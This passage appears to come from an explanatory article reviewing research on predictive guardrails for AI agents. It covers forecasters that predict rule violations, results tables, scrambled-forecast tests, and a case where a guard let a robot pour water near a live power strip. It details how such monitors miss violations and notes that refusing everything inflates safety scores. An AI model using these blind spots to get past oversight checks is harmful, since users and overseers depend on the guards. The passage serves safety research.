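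Zhao and colleagues also tested the forecasts separately from the agents that used them. They showed a forecaster a recording of an agent's work up to a certain action and asked whether that action or a particular later one would break a rule. The later action was up to six steps away for office work and up to three for household tasks.

The share of real violations that a forecaster catches is a more useful measure of safety than its accuracy. If 5 of 100 actions break a rule, a forecaster that always predicts "no violation" is 95% accurate but catches none of them. Accuracy often stayed fairly high as the forecast distance grew, but for several of the seven models tested, the share of violations caught fell sharply after the first step. Qwen-AgentWorld, a model specialised in predicting how an agent's surroundings respond, was comparatively steady, so training for prediction may help.

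They also compared single judgments like SafePred's with forecasts built one step at a time. Neither method was consistently better. For example, when looking six steps ahead, Qwen3.5-27B was more accurate working step by step but caught fewer violations. These results only partly support Chen and colleagues' decision to avoid step-by-step simulation.

To judge an action six steps away in this test, the forecaster must guess what the agent will decide in the meantime. The valve case requires no such guess because the solvent makes no decisions. A model might predict an agent's choices badly and still predict groundwater well, or the reverse. The recordings also don't show whether the first action caused the later violation, which a boundary check must determine.

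Xiong and colleagues found a similar weakness by varying how much of each run their guard had access to. Its average failure rate was 28.0% when it had only the first quarter of the run, 17.5% with half, 12.1% with three quarters and 7.2% with everything up to the current step. The signs of danger often appeared late, so a guard that must decide early has less evidence.

None of these studies tested the newest models of December 2026, which may forecast better. A stronger model could make fewer reasoning errors, but it still couldn't read a file it hasn't been given or foresee an attack that an outsider hasn't yet planned.

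### Scrambled forecasts

To test whether agents respond to a forecast's content, Zhao and colleagues damaged the forecasts in the binding arrangement. In one version, they replaced the explanation with unrelated text, such as a remark that the workspace contains several folders. In another, they reversed the forecast, so that risky actions appeared safe and safe ones risky. They also replaced the forecast with a trial run in a separate copy of the environment, much as Flowsh does with shell commands. The scores below are for Qwen3.5-27B on office work.

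| What the guard used | Safety | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| No added forecast | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal forecast | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Forecast with an unrelated explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Reversed forecast | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Trial run of the action | 84.7 | 78.3 |

The version with unrelated text kept the forecaster's yes-or-no verdict on whether the action was risky, as did three of the other four kinds of damage. The guard could still block actions on the basis of a real forecast, and only the explanation was missing. The agent was safer with unrelated text than with a real explanation, but that doesn't show that the content of a forecast hardly matters. The fall in completion suggests that the explanation had been helping the agent find an acceptable alternative.

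Only the reversed forecast changed the verdict. It produced the highest safety score in the table because the agent got so little done. With reversed forecasts, Gemini scored a perfect 100 for safety and 4.7 for completion. A controller that refuses everything would also score well on safety, so a safety score means little without a measure of useful work.

Of the methods in these studies, the trial run comes closest to a perfect forecast of the next step. For Qwen it was no better than the language model's prediction, and violations still occurred later in the task. For Gemini it raised safety from 72.2 to 82.4 and slightly improved completion. This suggests that inaccurate forecasts of the next step were a large part of the problem for at least some agents. But a trial run shows only what happens in the copied environment during the test, so a change of Python version would pass if the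 services that needed the old version didn't start until the following week.

A correct warning can fail to prevent harm. In one household task, a simulated robot was about to pour water into a mug beside a live power strip. The guard blocked the action and advised switching the strip off first. The robot tried, but the simulation didn't support that action. When the robot proposed pouring again, the forecaster rated the risk at 0.45, below the limit of 0.7, although its forecast still mentioned the live strip. The guard let the robot pour, and the task failed its safety check. The forecaster had predicted the danger both times, so the failure came from how it rated the risk and where the limit was set.

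### Agents that forecast without being asked

An agent without a predictive guardrail still makes its own predictions. In another of Zhao and colleagues' cases, an agent with no added forecast had to clean an electric fan. Before doing anything, it reasoned that liquid and spinning blades could hurt somebody, so it switched the fan off. The comparisons therefore measure the value of adding a second forecast to the agent's own. If the agent already foresees most of what the forecaster predicts, the second forecast will add little, even if the task requires foresight.

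Reactive guardrails that use language models blur the comparison in the same way. A designer can tell such a model to judge only the current state and action, but the model learned from text that often describes what actions lead to. If it blocks a command that erases a disk, it is presumably using what it learned about the command's effects. To test a check that made no predictions, researchers would have to use fixed rules, such as a list of forbidden commands, and even then whoever wrote the list would have done some forecasting in advance.
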